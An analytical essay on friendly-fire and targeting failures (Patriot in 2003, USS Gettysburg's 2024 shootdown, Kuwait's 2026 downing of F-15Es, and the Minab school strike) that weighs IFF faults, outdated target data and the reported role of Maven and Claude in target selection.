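Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction did no harm, though it might have done a great deal if another missile had come. Stricter control was reasonable given what commanders knew in early April. They had lost two aircraft in ten days for reasons they did not understand, and Iraq's ability to launch missiles was presumably shrinking as coalition troops advanced. However, a rule that let a battery engage a ballistic missile confirmed by another kind of sensor would have preserved more of the defence.

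### Hindsight and the recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It found that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, since a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. Hawley called this an obvious example of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Central Command later decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

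Contrary evidence does not by itself show that the director should have stopped the Patriot missile. Investigators knew that the target was a friendly aircraft and had months to look for the signs, whereas the director had seconds, and the signs would have been mixed with others that suggested an incoming missile. A fair test would be to show the same displays, at the same speed, to crews who did not know what had happened, and count how many would stop the Patriot missile.

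In 2006 the Army happened to run something close to that test when it tried out new Patriot software, partly designed to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley observed the trials and reports that friendly fire, and the conditions that lead to it, were still "all-too-frequent". The comparison is loose because these crews were not watching a replay of the F/A-18 incident. But if other crews made similar mistakes in a test held partly to prevent them, the director's failure was probably an ordinary one.

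The director can be criticized more strongly for the order to bring launchers to ready before the launch. That order was dangerous because the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director could have known at the time. The commanders who had combined standby launchers with automatic mode share the blame, since that combination meant a routine order could fire a missile.

Hindsight can also make an accident seem inevitable. Hawley called the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen", and his warnings before the war give that claim some credibility. Yet Patriot crews went through the 1991 war, which also had crowded skies, without shooting down a friendly aircraft.

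### How crews question the system now

The Army later replaced standby launchers with a feature called Weapon Safe. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that Weapon Safe stops automatic launches in the same way, but requires an operator to explicitly consent to engage a particular track. An order to get ready should therefore not fire a missile by itself.

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a test IFF signal with a control centre after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit to warn the crew of any IFF failure. Procedures for aircraft without IFF already existed in 2003, but ZG710's crew could not use them because they did not know their IFF had failed.

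Hawley's is still the most detailed recent account of Patriot training. By 2017, instructors were using scenarios based on the 2003 shootdowns and teaching crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change may be the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But courses had not become much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before mastering this one, and tests of new software still produced errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. The Cove argues that Australian crews who will operate NASAMS, a newer air defence system with similar automation, will also need to understand why the system makes a recommendation and when to reject it.

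A query is most useful when the radar data are right and the label is wrong. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had compared its speed and height with those of the missiles Iraq was likely to have, they might have seen that the match was poor. Interference is harder to catch this way because a false track's speed and height are also false, so the crew would need another sensor to expose it. At Dhahran there was no track to query, so only a limit on running time or a second radar could have revealed the fault.

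## USS Gettysburg and its own aircraft, December 2024

At about 2:25 a.m. Yemen time on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* opened fire on fighters returning to the carrier it was protecting, the USS *Harry S. Truman*. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. Another narrowly missed a second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) system had had problems for weeks. It was not working properly that night, and the sailors on watch did not know that.

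The US Navy's investigation report is 152 pages long, and the version released in December 2025 is heavily redacted. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. It does not mention faulty equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, but also lists the IFF malfunction among the causes. The fullest press account, TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, quotes the investigators at length on equipment faults.

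### The night of the strikes

The *Gettysburg* reached the Red Sea on 18 December, according to Marine Corps Times, and directed air defence for the whole strike group. It took no part in planning the group's first strike on Yemen. The Aviationist quotes the investigators' finding that the sailors on duty at the cruiser's consoles did not understand when the strike would happen, how the aircraft would return or how the Houthis might respond.

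The strike aircraft launched at about 8 p.m. local time. Link 16, the datalink on which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, was down from about 9 p.m. until just after midnight. The Houthis struck back sooner than the crews had expected. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the carrier strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the *Gettysburg*, told investigators that the change surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

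The cruiser was poorly prepared to track the defending jets as they flew home. The watch was changing in its combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because the ship's helicopter was landing, and they restored it only shortly before the shooting. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar surveillance aircraft, was overhead but was having radar trouble. People on the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but two Super Hornets were still returning, and they appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown".

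The first target, a jet fitted out as a tanker, had just refuelled the second. The tanker's crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. The cruiser fired again 92 seconds later, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). The second crew lit their afterburners and were ready to eject, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The *Gettysburg* was about to fire on a third jet when somebody on board shouted "abort".

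Central Command left most of this out of its first official account. It said the lost jet had just flown off the carrier (Fortune, 2024), but the jet was about to land. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* points out that the statement mentioned only that aircraft.

### What the watch team had to go on

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* is more detailed than the other sources but less reliable. Its author, Kevin Eyer, is a retired captain who commanded three cruisers with the Aegis combat system, which the *Gettysburg* also carries. He wrote the essay by February 2025, before the Navy had finished investigating, and relied on people he does not name. The table marks the claims that only his essay supports.

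| Signs that the tracks were hostile | Signs that the identification equipment was failing |
|---|---|
| The Houthis had attacked the group for several hours with cruise missiles and drones, and the crew seemed unsure whether the attack was over. | Several watchstanders had seen frequent IFF trouble. Old replies stayed on the display, encrypted replies did not appear, and replies did not match up with tracks from other ships. |
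| The crew believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so an aircraft still in the air seemed unlikely to be one of their own. | Link 16 had been getting worse for weeks, with repeated outages. The latest had lasted about three hours and had ended little more than two hours before the shots. |
| The screens showed the jets as "unknown", with no valid IFF reply and nothing from Link 16 to mark them as friends. | Early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that lets the ship share tracks and identities with others, as Business Insider reports. |
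| One jet dropped off the radar during the helicopter landing, and an operator took it for an incoming missile when it reappeared (Eyer only). | The network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft was down, and the ship had not reported it (Eyer only). |

The long attack was good evidence that a contact was a missile, because it raised the base rate of missiles. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* notes that the attack came straight after the group's first strike, which meant that many friendly aircraft also had to come back. The other signs of hostility were weaker than they looked. A jet with a working transponder could still show as "unknown" if the ship's equipment lost its reply. The same failure may have supported the belief that everyone had landed, since the screen looks much the same whether friendly aircraft are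 on deck or the ship has stopped recognising them.

Eyer also says that IFF replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and identifications based on an aircraft's radar emissions all passed through one program in the Aegis system, where messages of each kind could get stuck. An officer who saw no friendly sign from any of the three sources might reasonably have thought that three separate checks had failed to find a friend. If Eyer is right, one software fault could have blocked all three. The investigation supports part of this account, because it lists both the IFF and the Link 16 position reports among the ship's deficiencies.

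Eyer also says that Aegis automatically sends an encrypted IFF challenge before any missile launch and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. But if the ship cannot receive or process replies, the system permits the shot. The crew may then treat one missing reply as two separate pieces of evidence that the aircraft is hostile, as a Patriot crew did with a British Tornado in 2003.

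### How much the missing reply was worth

The opening section's figures for a missing IFF reply show what the watch team lost by not knowing about the fault. The assumed reply rates are 95% for friendly aircraft when the equipment works, 30% for friendly aircraft when it is failing, and zero for enemy aircraft. The table applies these rates to three starting probabilities that an aircraft is hostile. The lowest, 10%, might suit a crew that knows its own jets are still coming back, and the highest, 90%, might suit one that believes they have all landed.

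| Chance that the track is a missile, before the missing reply | After it, if the crew is sure IFF works | After it, if the crew sees a one-in-five chance of a fault | After it, if the crew knows IFF is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 38% | 14% |
| 50% | 95% | 85% | 59% |
| 90% | 99% | 98% | 93% |

In the top row, knowing that IFF was failing makes a great difference. If failing to fire at a real missile is twice as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, the firing threshold is 33%, and a crew that trusts the equipment should fire while one that knows about the fault should not. In the bottom row, knowing about the fault changes almost nothing, because a crew convinced that no friendly aircraft were in the air would have fired either way. The false belief about the aircraft therefore mattered at least as much as the one about the equipment. The two beliefs were connected, though,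 because a watch team that knew IFF and Link 16 were unreliable would have had to ask how it knew that everyone had landed.

A captain protecting a carrier with thousands of people aboard might also consider failing to stop a missile ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet. The threshold for firing would then be 9%, so a 14% chance of a missile would justify firing if there were no time to check. Under those assumptions, knowing about the fault would have given him a strong reason to ask the carrier first, but not enough reason to hold fire if he had no time to ask.

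It would also have affected how he took the answer. Suppose somebody on the carrier says the track is friendly, and such a report is 18 times as likely when the track is a friend as when it is a missile. For a crew that started at 14%, the chance of a missile falls below 1%. For a crew that had reached 99.4% (the unrounded figure in the bottom row), it falls only to 91%, and the captain would still fire. According to Eyer, at least one person did broadcast on the air defence circuit that the jet was a friend, but not forcefully or persistently enough to get through. The investigators found that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Noise may explain that, but even a warning the captain heard clearly would have had to overcome a great deal of misplaced certainty.

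### The fault record at the change of watch

Quite a few people on the *Gettysburg* knew that its identification equipment was unreliable. Several watchstanders told investigators about the IFF failures, which the strike group had left largely unaddressed, according to Marine Corps Times. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. That figure comes second-hand from an unnamed account, so it deserves little weight. The milder finding, that the systems failed often and in several ways, is enough to show that they had a bad record.

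TWZ reports that the crew did not properly report the failures up the chain of command. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. WHRO reports that some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours. If they stayed at their consoles through the change, someone who had seen the earlier trouble may still have been in the room.

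A handover note that read "IFF intermittent" might not have been enough. Intermittent faults are easy to discount because the equipment often works when somebody checks it. The incoming watch also needed to hear that a missing reply was now weak evidence that an aircraft was not friendly, that it could not rely on Link 16 to make up for the fault, and that somebody should ask the carrier about any unknown track before the ship fired.

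The new watch could also have tested the equipment on an aircraft it knew to be friendly, such as the Hawkeye overhead. Given the figures above, a watch team that put the chance of a fault at 20% should raise it to 78% if the Hawkeye's reply was also missing and lower it to 7% if the reply appeared. The test would take seconds, but a crew won't think to run it unless they already suspect the equipment.

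The investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The watchstanders expected the equipment to work because it was supposed to and nobody had told them otherwise. They believed a friendly jet would appear on the screen as a friend, so they assumed an unknown track was not friendly. The crew were wrong about what their equipment could show, whereas officers on the *Vincennes* in 1988 had accepted a false story about the aircraft even though their computer held the right data.

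Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) describes this as over-reliance on the ship's technology, which is fair if it means that the crew trusted the equipment to identify any friendly aircraft. The screens showed the jets as unknown, and because of that trust the crew decided they were missiles.

### "Neither reasonable nor prudent"

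The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* and most other outlets. TWZ quotes the phrase as "neither responsible nor prudent". Investigators found the decision wrong given the "totality of information available" to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship, and that his team could not help him regain it.

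That test is demanding, because information can be available to a captain without his knowing it, if it is in a subordinate's memory or on a screen that nobody is watching. The captain seems to have believed that the jets were back, that IFF worked and that the attack might still be going on. Judged only on those beliefs, his decision to fire was defensible. But the investigators considered him partly responsible for holding them. They wrote that he had the ability to have understood and mitigated both the equipment's condition and his crew's lack of proficiency.

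Much of this criticism applies to the hours and weeks before the shot. The captain could have asked at the change of watch which identification systems were working, or ordered his officers to confirm with the carrier that every jet was aboard. The ship fired the first missile mainly because he had not taken such steps.

The second shot is harder to excuse, because it came 92 seconds later, when evidence of a mistake was arriving. At about the time of the first shot, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile. Somebody then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The public accounts don't make clear whether that call came before the second launch. The battle watch captain, the officer who monitored the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose reports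 the finding that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the *Gettysburg* from firing on the second jet.

The navy's usual way of running air defence made that silence more dangerous. Under "command by negation", Eyer explains, the ship in charge of air defence acts on its own judgement unless the admiral overrules it. This is quick, but it lets a captain take silence as consent. A captain who hears nothing cannot tell whether the admiral's staff have checked the target and agree, or are still working out what is happening.

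Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, partly blamed himself. When he signed off on the investigation, he wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. He thought a better assessment would have encouraged people to question what they were told and back each other up.

Accumulated risk is easy to underestimate because each problem can seem tolerable on its own. Suppose a ship has four independent ways to recognise a friendly jet, and each misses one jet in ten. All four will miss the same jet once in 10,000 times. If each worsens until it misses half the jets, all four will miss the same jet once in 16 times. The risk is higher still if the failures share a cause, as Eyer suggests some of Gettysburg's did. A commander who asks about each system separately may not notice how little protection is left.

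### The case for the crew

The *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of supply ships had cut a planned exercise for the whole group from ten days to two. A strike group official told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out what did not work and try another way. The watch team therefore had little experience of how the *Truman*'s jets returned to the carrier, and would have been slower to recognise a normal approach when the equipment failed to label a jet as friendly.

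The watchstanders were probably tired as well, and the investigators thought that physiological and psychological factors may have reduced their ability to follow what was happening. Time was also short, because a subsonic cruise missile ten nautical miles away is little more than a minute from impact. A captain who spends half of that time on the radio loses much of his chance of shooting it down.

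Eyer's strongest point in the crew's favour is that the Navy delivered the Aegis software with faults it had not disclosed to the ship. He considers that normal for minor defects, since no program is perfect and operators could do little with a list of obscure errors. But he believes the *Gettysburg*'s version was rushed and had serious defects. If so, operators who saw a missing reply could not have known how many replies the program was losing, or that the same fault could affect Link 16.

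His account does not clear the ship of blame, and he does not claim that it does. He says one operator had received a valid reply from the jet earlier that night and could have stopped the engagement. Another, he says, recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking up, and the message got stuck in the computer. Press accounts of the official report do not include these details, but they fit the report's finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting.

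That finding is the main obstacle to any defence based on the pressure of the moment, but it is more a criticism of the strike group than of Hodges. Information spread among a dozen people, some on another ship, is not much use to a captain with a minute to decide unless they have practised getting it to him. They failed to get it to him because they had had too few days together and a poor handover, and the commanders who sent the ship into combat in that condition were partly responsible for both.

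It is unclear whether the Navy removed Hodges because of the shooting. Marine Corps Times reports that it relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. A Navy official told reporters that "accountability actions" had ranged from making sailors requalify for their watch duties to proceedings under military law, but would not say who had faced which action.

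### A fault on other ships

A Navy officer told reporters in December 2025 that the IFF problem was "across the board", not just on the *Gettysburg*, and that the service had worked with industry to find and correct it. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shooting correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and was still fixing the remaining faults when the officer spoke.

More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. If their crews saw the same trouble, each could easily have blamed a few odd displays on its own equipment or operators. Anyone comparing the ships' records would have had a much better chance of recognising a design fault. Reports from other ships with the same software are therefore nearly as relevant to a captain as his own ship's history. There had also been an earlier case of friendly fire in the same campaign, in February 2024, when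 a German warship mistakenly fired on an American Reaper drone. Business Insider reports that the missiles failed to reach it only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives, led by the centre that teaches tactics to its surface ship crews. The admiral in charge of the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of commands so that they could change their own procedures. According to Breaking Defense, a new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for incorporating lessons from such incidents into future training. Software repairs should make missing replies rarer, but training still matters because repairs cannot ensure that one watch tells the next about any remaining fault.

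### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Friendly fire brought down American aircraft again on 2 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15E Strike Eagles during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew ejected and were in stable condition. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and the cause was under investigation at the time of the statement.

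"Air defences" could mean missile batteries or fighters. The next day, unnamed people familiar with the case said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former US Air Force pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival pointed to small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. This is an inference, but it fits images that appear to show an F-15E falling without its tail fins.

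The magazine could not establish whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. The former pilot thought the lack of a friendly reply would not by itself have justified firing, since a fighter pilot who gets none is supposed to go and look at the aircraft, and an F-15E that is just flying along shows no hostile intent. If a Kuwaiti fighter did fire from close behind, its pilot probably had a chance to look first, unlike the *Gettysburg*'s crew, who were miles away in the dark.

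The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, and Kuwait's defence ministry said that its forces had engaged several hostile targets around dawn. A hostile jet was also possible, since press reports in late April said that an Iranian F-5 fighter had got through the defences in Kuwait at some point in the campaign. The loss of all three aircraft may have resulted from a single mistake, because if the jets were flying together, a pilot who had misidentified one would probably have taken the other two for enemies as well.

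## The Minab school strike of February 2026 and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. The building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American target data still listed it as part of the base. The officers who planned the strike had far longer to decide than the crew of the *Gettysburg*, and their target could not move. According to press reports, their software had also displayed warnings that the data were old.

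The president at first accused Iran, and by July the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame, the Associated Press (2026) reported. However, the evidence of American responsibility is strong. A preliminary US military inquiry found in March that the United States was responsible, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, adds that missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war. It reports that three missiles hit the school compound. After the first, the principal moved the children into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second hit that room.

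Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen's July report for CNN. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Reuters (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva gave a figure of 150 students, and Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Iran Prism, an anonymous website hostile to the Iranian government, writes that the rights group Hengaw had confirmed only 58 deaths after three weeks of identifying victims by name. Confirming names takes time, so that number is better read as a minimum than as a competing total.

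### How the school stayed on the list

Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside the IRGC compound. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and it had its own entrance. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone, there was a sports field on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. Images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the yard, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarizes an earlier CNN report.

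The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the Pentagon's main target database, kept listing the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used that outdated entry to create the strike coordinates. People familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account, so the missiles probably hit the building that planners had chosen.

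According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and flagged it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. In a letter to the defence secretary in July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after that warning.

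If each reviewer of a target started from the same entry and the same old pictures, the later reviews added almost no evidence, even though they made the target look better supported. The same applies to reviews by the military lawyers who check that targets are lawful. Just Security points out that a legal review that relied on the DIA's label would not have exposed the mistake.

The Decoder reports that the imagery was seven years old, while Harici reports that the records for the base were more than ten years old. Both could be right if somebody checked an entry from before 2016 against an image from about 2019. In that case, the fence should have been visible in the image, and newer imagery would not have helped a reviewer who did not look for changes.

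The military had long known that its target data went out of date. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after planners relied on an outdated map.

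### The warnings that commanders bypassed

American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

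In July, CNN's sources described a more direct warning. The target-development software displayed alerts that intelligence on some Iranian sites was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (CNN, quoted by Common Dreams). A senior officer had to approve each target before it went on a strike list. Three sources said that senior commanders bypassed the alerts. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and said that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

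Before the war, analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish. Harici reports that they began with moving targets and sites that threatened American forces, and left fixed sites for later. That was a sensible order for checking, but it should also have affected the order of attack, because a building that was not urgent enough to check before the first day was probably not urgent enough to strike that day. The best argument for striking early is surprise, since boats and crews may leave a naval base once a war begins, but this justifies attacking the docks better than it justifies attacking an unverified building at the edge of the compound.

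The Patriot computer at Dhahran in 1991 gave its crew no sign of a fault, but according to CNN, the software used at Minab showed the doubt to people who had the authority to wait.

### How much the warning was worth

An alert that a record is old does not identify the building as a school. Suppose, for illustration, that one military building in 200 passes into civilian use each year. Of 1,000 buildings that analysts listed as military ten years ago, about 50 would now be civilian. An age warning would appear on all 1,000 records, so a commander could not use it to identify the 50 that were wrong.

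The commander would still know that about one label in 20 was false. At those odds, attacking an unchecked building makes sense only if hitting a civilian building is less than 19 times as bad as leaving a military one standing. Few people would accept that when the civilian building might be full of children and the military building is one of many on a base.

The check would also have been quick, since 32 analysts spending 15 minutes on each building could look at all 1,000 in one eight-hour shift. If a recent satellite picture reveals nine in ten changes to civilian use, a building that still looks military has only about a 1-in-190 chance of being civilian. A proper review would take longer, but even this brief one would have had a good chance of spotting a painted playground.

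Some targeting experts hope to automate part of the work by comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps. The table assumes that this comparison would flag 90% of the buildings that are now civilian and 5% of those that are still military.

| Alert | Records it marks, out of 1,000 | Share of marked buildings that are now civilian |
|---|---|---|
| The record is ten years old | 1,000 | 5% |
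| The record conflicts with a public map | about 93 | 49% |
| An analyst has noted that this site is now a school | 1 | nearly all |

The map is useful because it is independent of the DIA's entry. Even if analysts overlooked a fence, parents could still find the school online. An enemy could exploit this by labelling a barracks as a school, so a mismatch should prompt someone to look at the site, not automatically remove it from the target list. A better alert helps only if commanders act on it. They reportedly bypassed the age warnings because they were in a hurry, and checking 93 conflicts with a map would also have slowed them down, though much less than checking 1,000 old records.

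### An investigation still unreleased in November

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this third stage by early July, which sources called unprecedented for a strike this prominent. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced it.

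An officer from outside Central Command submitted that investigation's findings in April, and Central Command kept them. The US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. Trump said in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The Pentagon had still not released the findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

Almost all public information about the bypassed warnings comes from anonymous sources. Some may work for agencies that share the blame and would prefer it to fall on commanders. Their account is plausible because the alerts, the old records and the rush are consistent with one another, but nobody outside the government can yet check it.

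According to CNN's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned in interviews, while other commanders kept choosing targets in Iran. This secrecy was also a practical problem, because those commanders needed to know which kinds of records had proved wrong.

### What Maven and Claude did

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite imagery, radar data and intelligence reports in one program. Officers can use it to plan in minutes a strike that once took hours or days. It can also suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions. In the first 24 hours of the war, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with its help, by O'Connor's account, and the total reached 13,000 after a month.

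Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven does. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents. The Decoder reports that Claude, as part of Maven, also suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets. None of these accounts establishes whether Maven or Claude proposed the school, ranked it or only displayed a target already on the list.

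Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. Albergotti's sources agree. They describe the base as a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance, from a list the United States has built over decades. AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. The DIA's entry was already wrong in 2016, the year before the Pentagon began Project Maven, which supports the sources' account.

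Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. That is true of a system told to make those checks, but a model asked to summarise the DIA's file would probably have repeated the error in it. The military's best tool for finding changes was software that could compare images pixel by pixel, but reviewers normally sent it only the sites where they had already noticed something odd.

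### Whether speed made the checks nominal

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that officers have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence behind each target. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping would have had 86 seconds for each. Many people shared the work, so the real figure was higher, but the calculation shows how quickly approval can become a formality.

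The argument fits Minab only in part. Planners had years to check a deliberate target, and reviewers would normally have rechecked it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But the demand for a very long list of first-day targets seems to be why so many old entries went unchecked. With slower planning tools, officers might have settled for a shorter list and left out the doubtful buildings. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies current practice "can speed up that type of error".

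Lawfare argues that the real problem is a "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection", not whether AI was involved. This explanation fits the public evidence best. People made the error and missed chances to correct it, and AI may have increased the number of uncorrected entries that led to strikes.

Critics also cite Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, reported by the Air Force Times, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe the 2026 system. They also measure object recognition, whereas targeting at Minab required knowing who was using the building.

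### When the recommendation comes from a statistical model

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a hearing on military AI that a congressional human rights commission held in September 2026. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, testified that statistical AI can fail differently from traditional software. A small change in the input can produce a substantially different output, and it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

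Officers cannot rely on errors from outdated information being obvious. In June 1980, erratic missile counts helped officers recognise a fault. But a language model that summarises an outdated file may produce a clear paragraph consistent with everything else in the file. The software gives no warning because it is working normally.

An officer could test for the instability Chapa describes by changing the input slightly and seeing whether the recommendation changes. This test would not reveal an outdated record. If the database lists a building as a naval base, the model will recommend it as a target however the officer words the request.

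Several recommendations can also rest on one source. If a program summarises the DIA's entry, ranks the building and proposes a weapon for it, the officer sees three results that agree, but all three assume the entry is right. Just Security warns that AI may have given the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence", though it treats this as a possibility for investigators to examine.

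Because the records share a source, analysts can check a whole list by sampling. If 5% of the old records were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one bad record. At 15 minutes per record, two analysts could check the sample in a day. If they had found one school in it, commanders would have known that the rest of the list needed checking. Finding no bad records would have been less conclusive, since by the rule of three the error rate could still have been as high as about 5%.

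Recommendations that are hard to reconstruct cause problems before a strike as well as after it. An officer can ask a human analyst which satellite image a judgement came from and when it was taken. With a statistical model, the officer may be able to find out which documents it received but not why it ranked one building above another. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person who presses it may lack the time, information or ability to challenge the recommendation.

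### What the law asks of a commander in doubt

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives. Whether a building qualifies depends on the circumstances at the time, so its past use is not enough to justify an attack. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a normally civilian building, such as a school, for military purposes, attackers must presume that it is not.

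The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security treats the duty to verify and the definition of a military objective as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. The American interpretation is more forgiving in one respect, since it accepts an attack made in the good-faith belief that the target was lawful, provided the commander had reasonable grounds for that belief.

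The Pentagon has moved closer to the treaty's presumption of civilian status. Until 2023, it denied in its law of war manual that customary law contained such a presumption. In July of that year, it revised the manual to instruct commanders to assume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

It is debatable whether either version would have stopped the Minab strike. The planners had the DIA's entry, which listed the building as military, and may have felt no doubt. But an alert that the entry needed checking meant they did not know the building's current use, which is a good reason for doubt. The nearby base did not settle the question, because a school beside a military target is still a civilian site, as the lawyer Elise Baker told the Daily Herald.

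What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A ship's captain with a missile a minute away can do very little. According to Just Security, it is hard to reconcile "everything feasible" with using years-old data on a fixed site that the United States could observe freely, when even unclassified satellite images showed the building had become a school.

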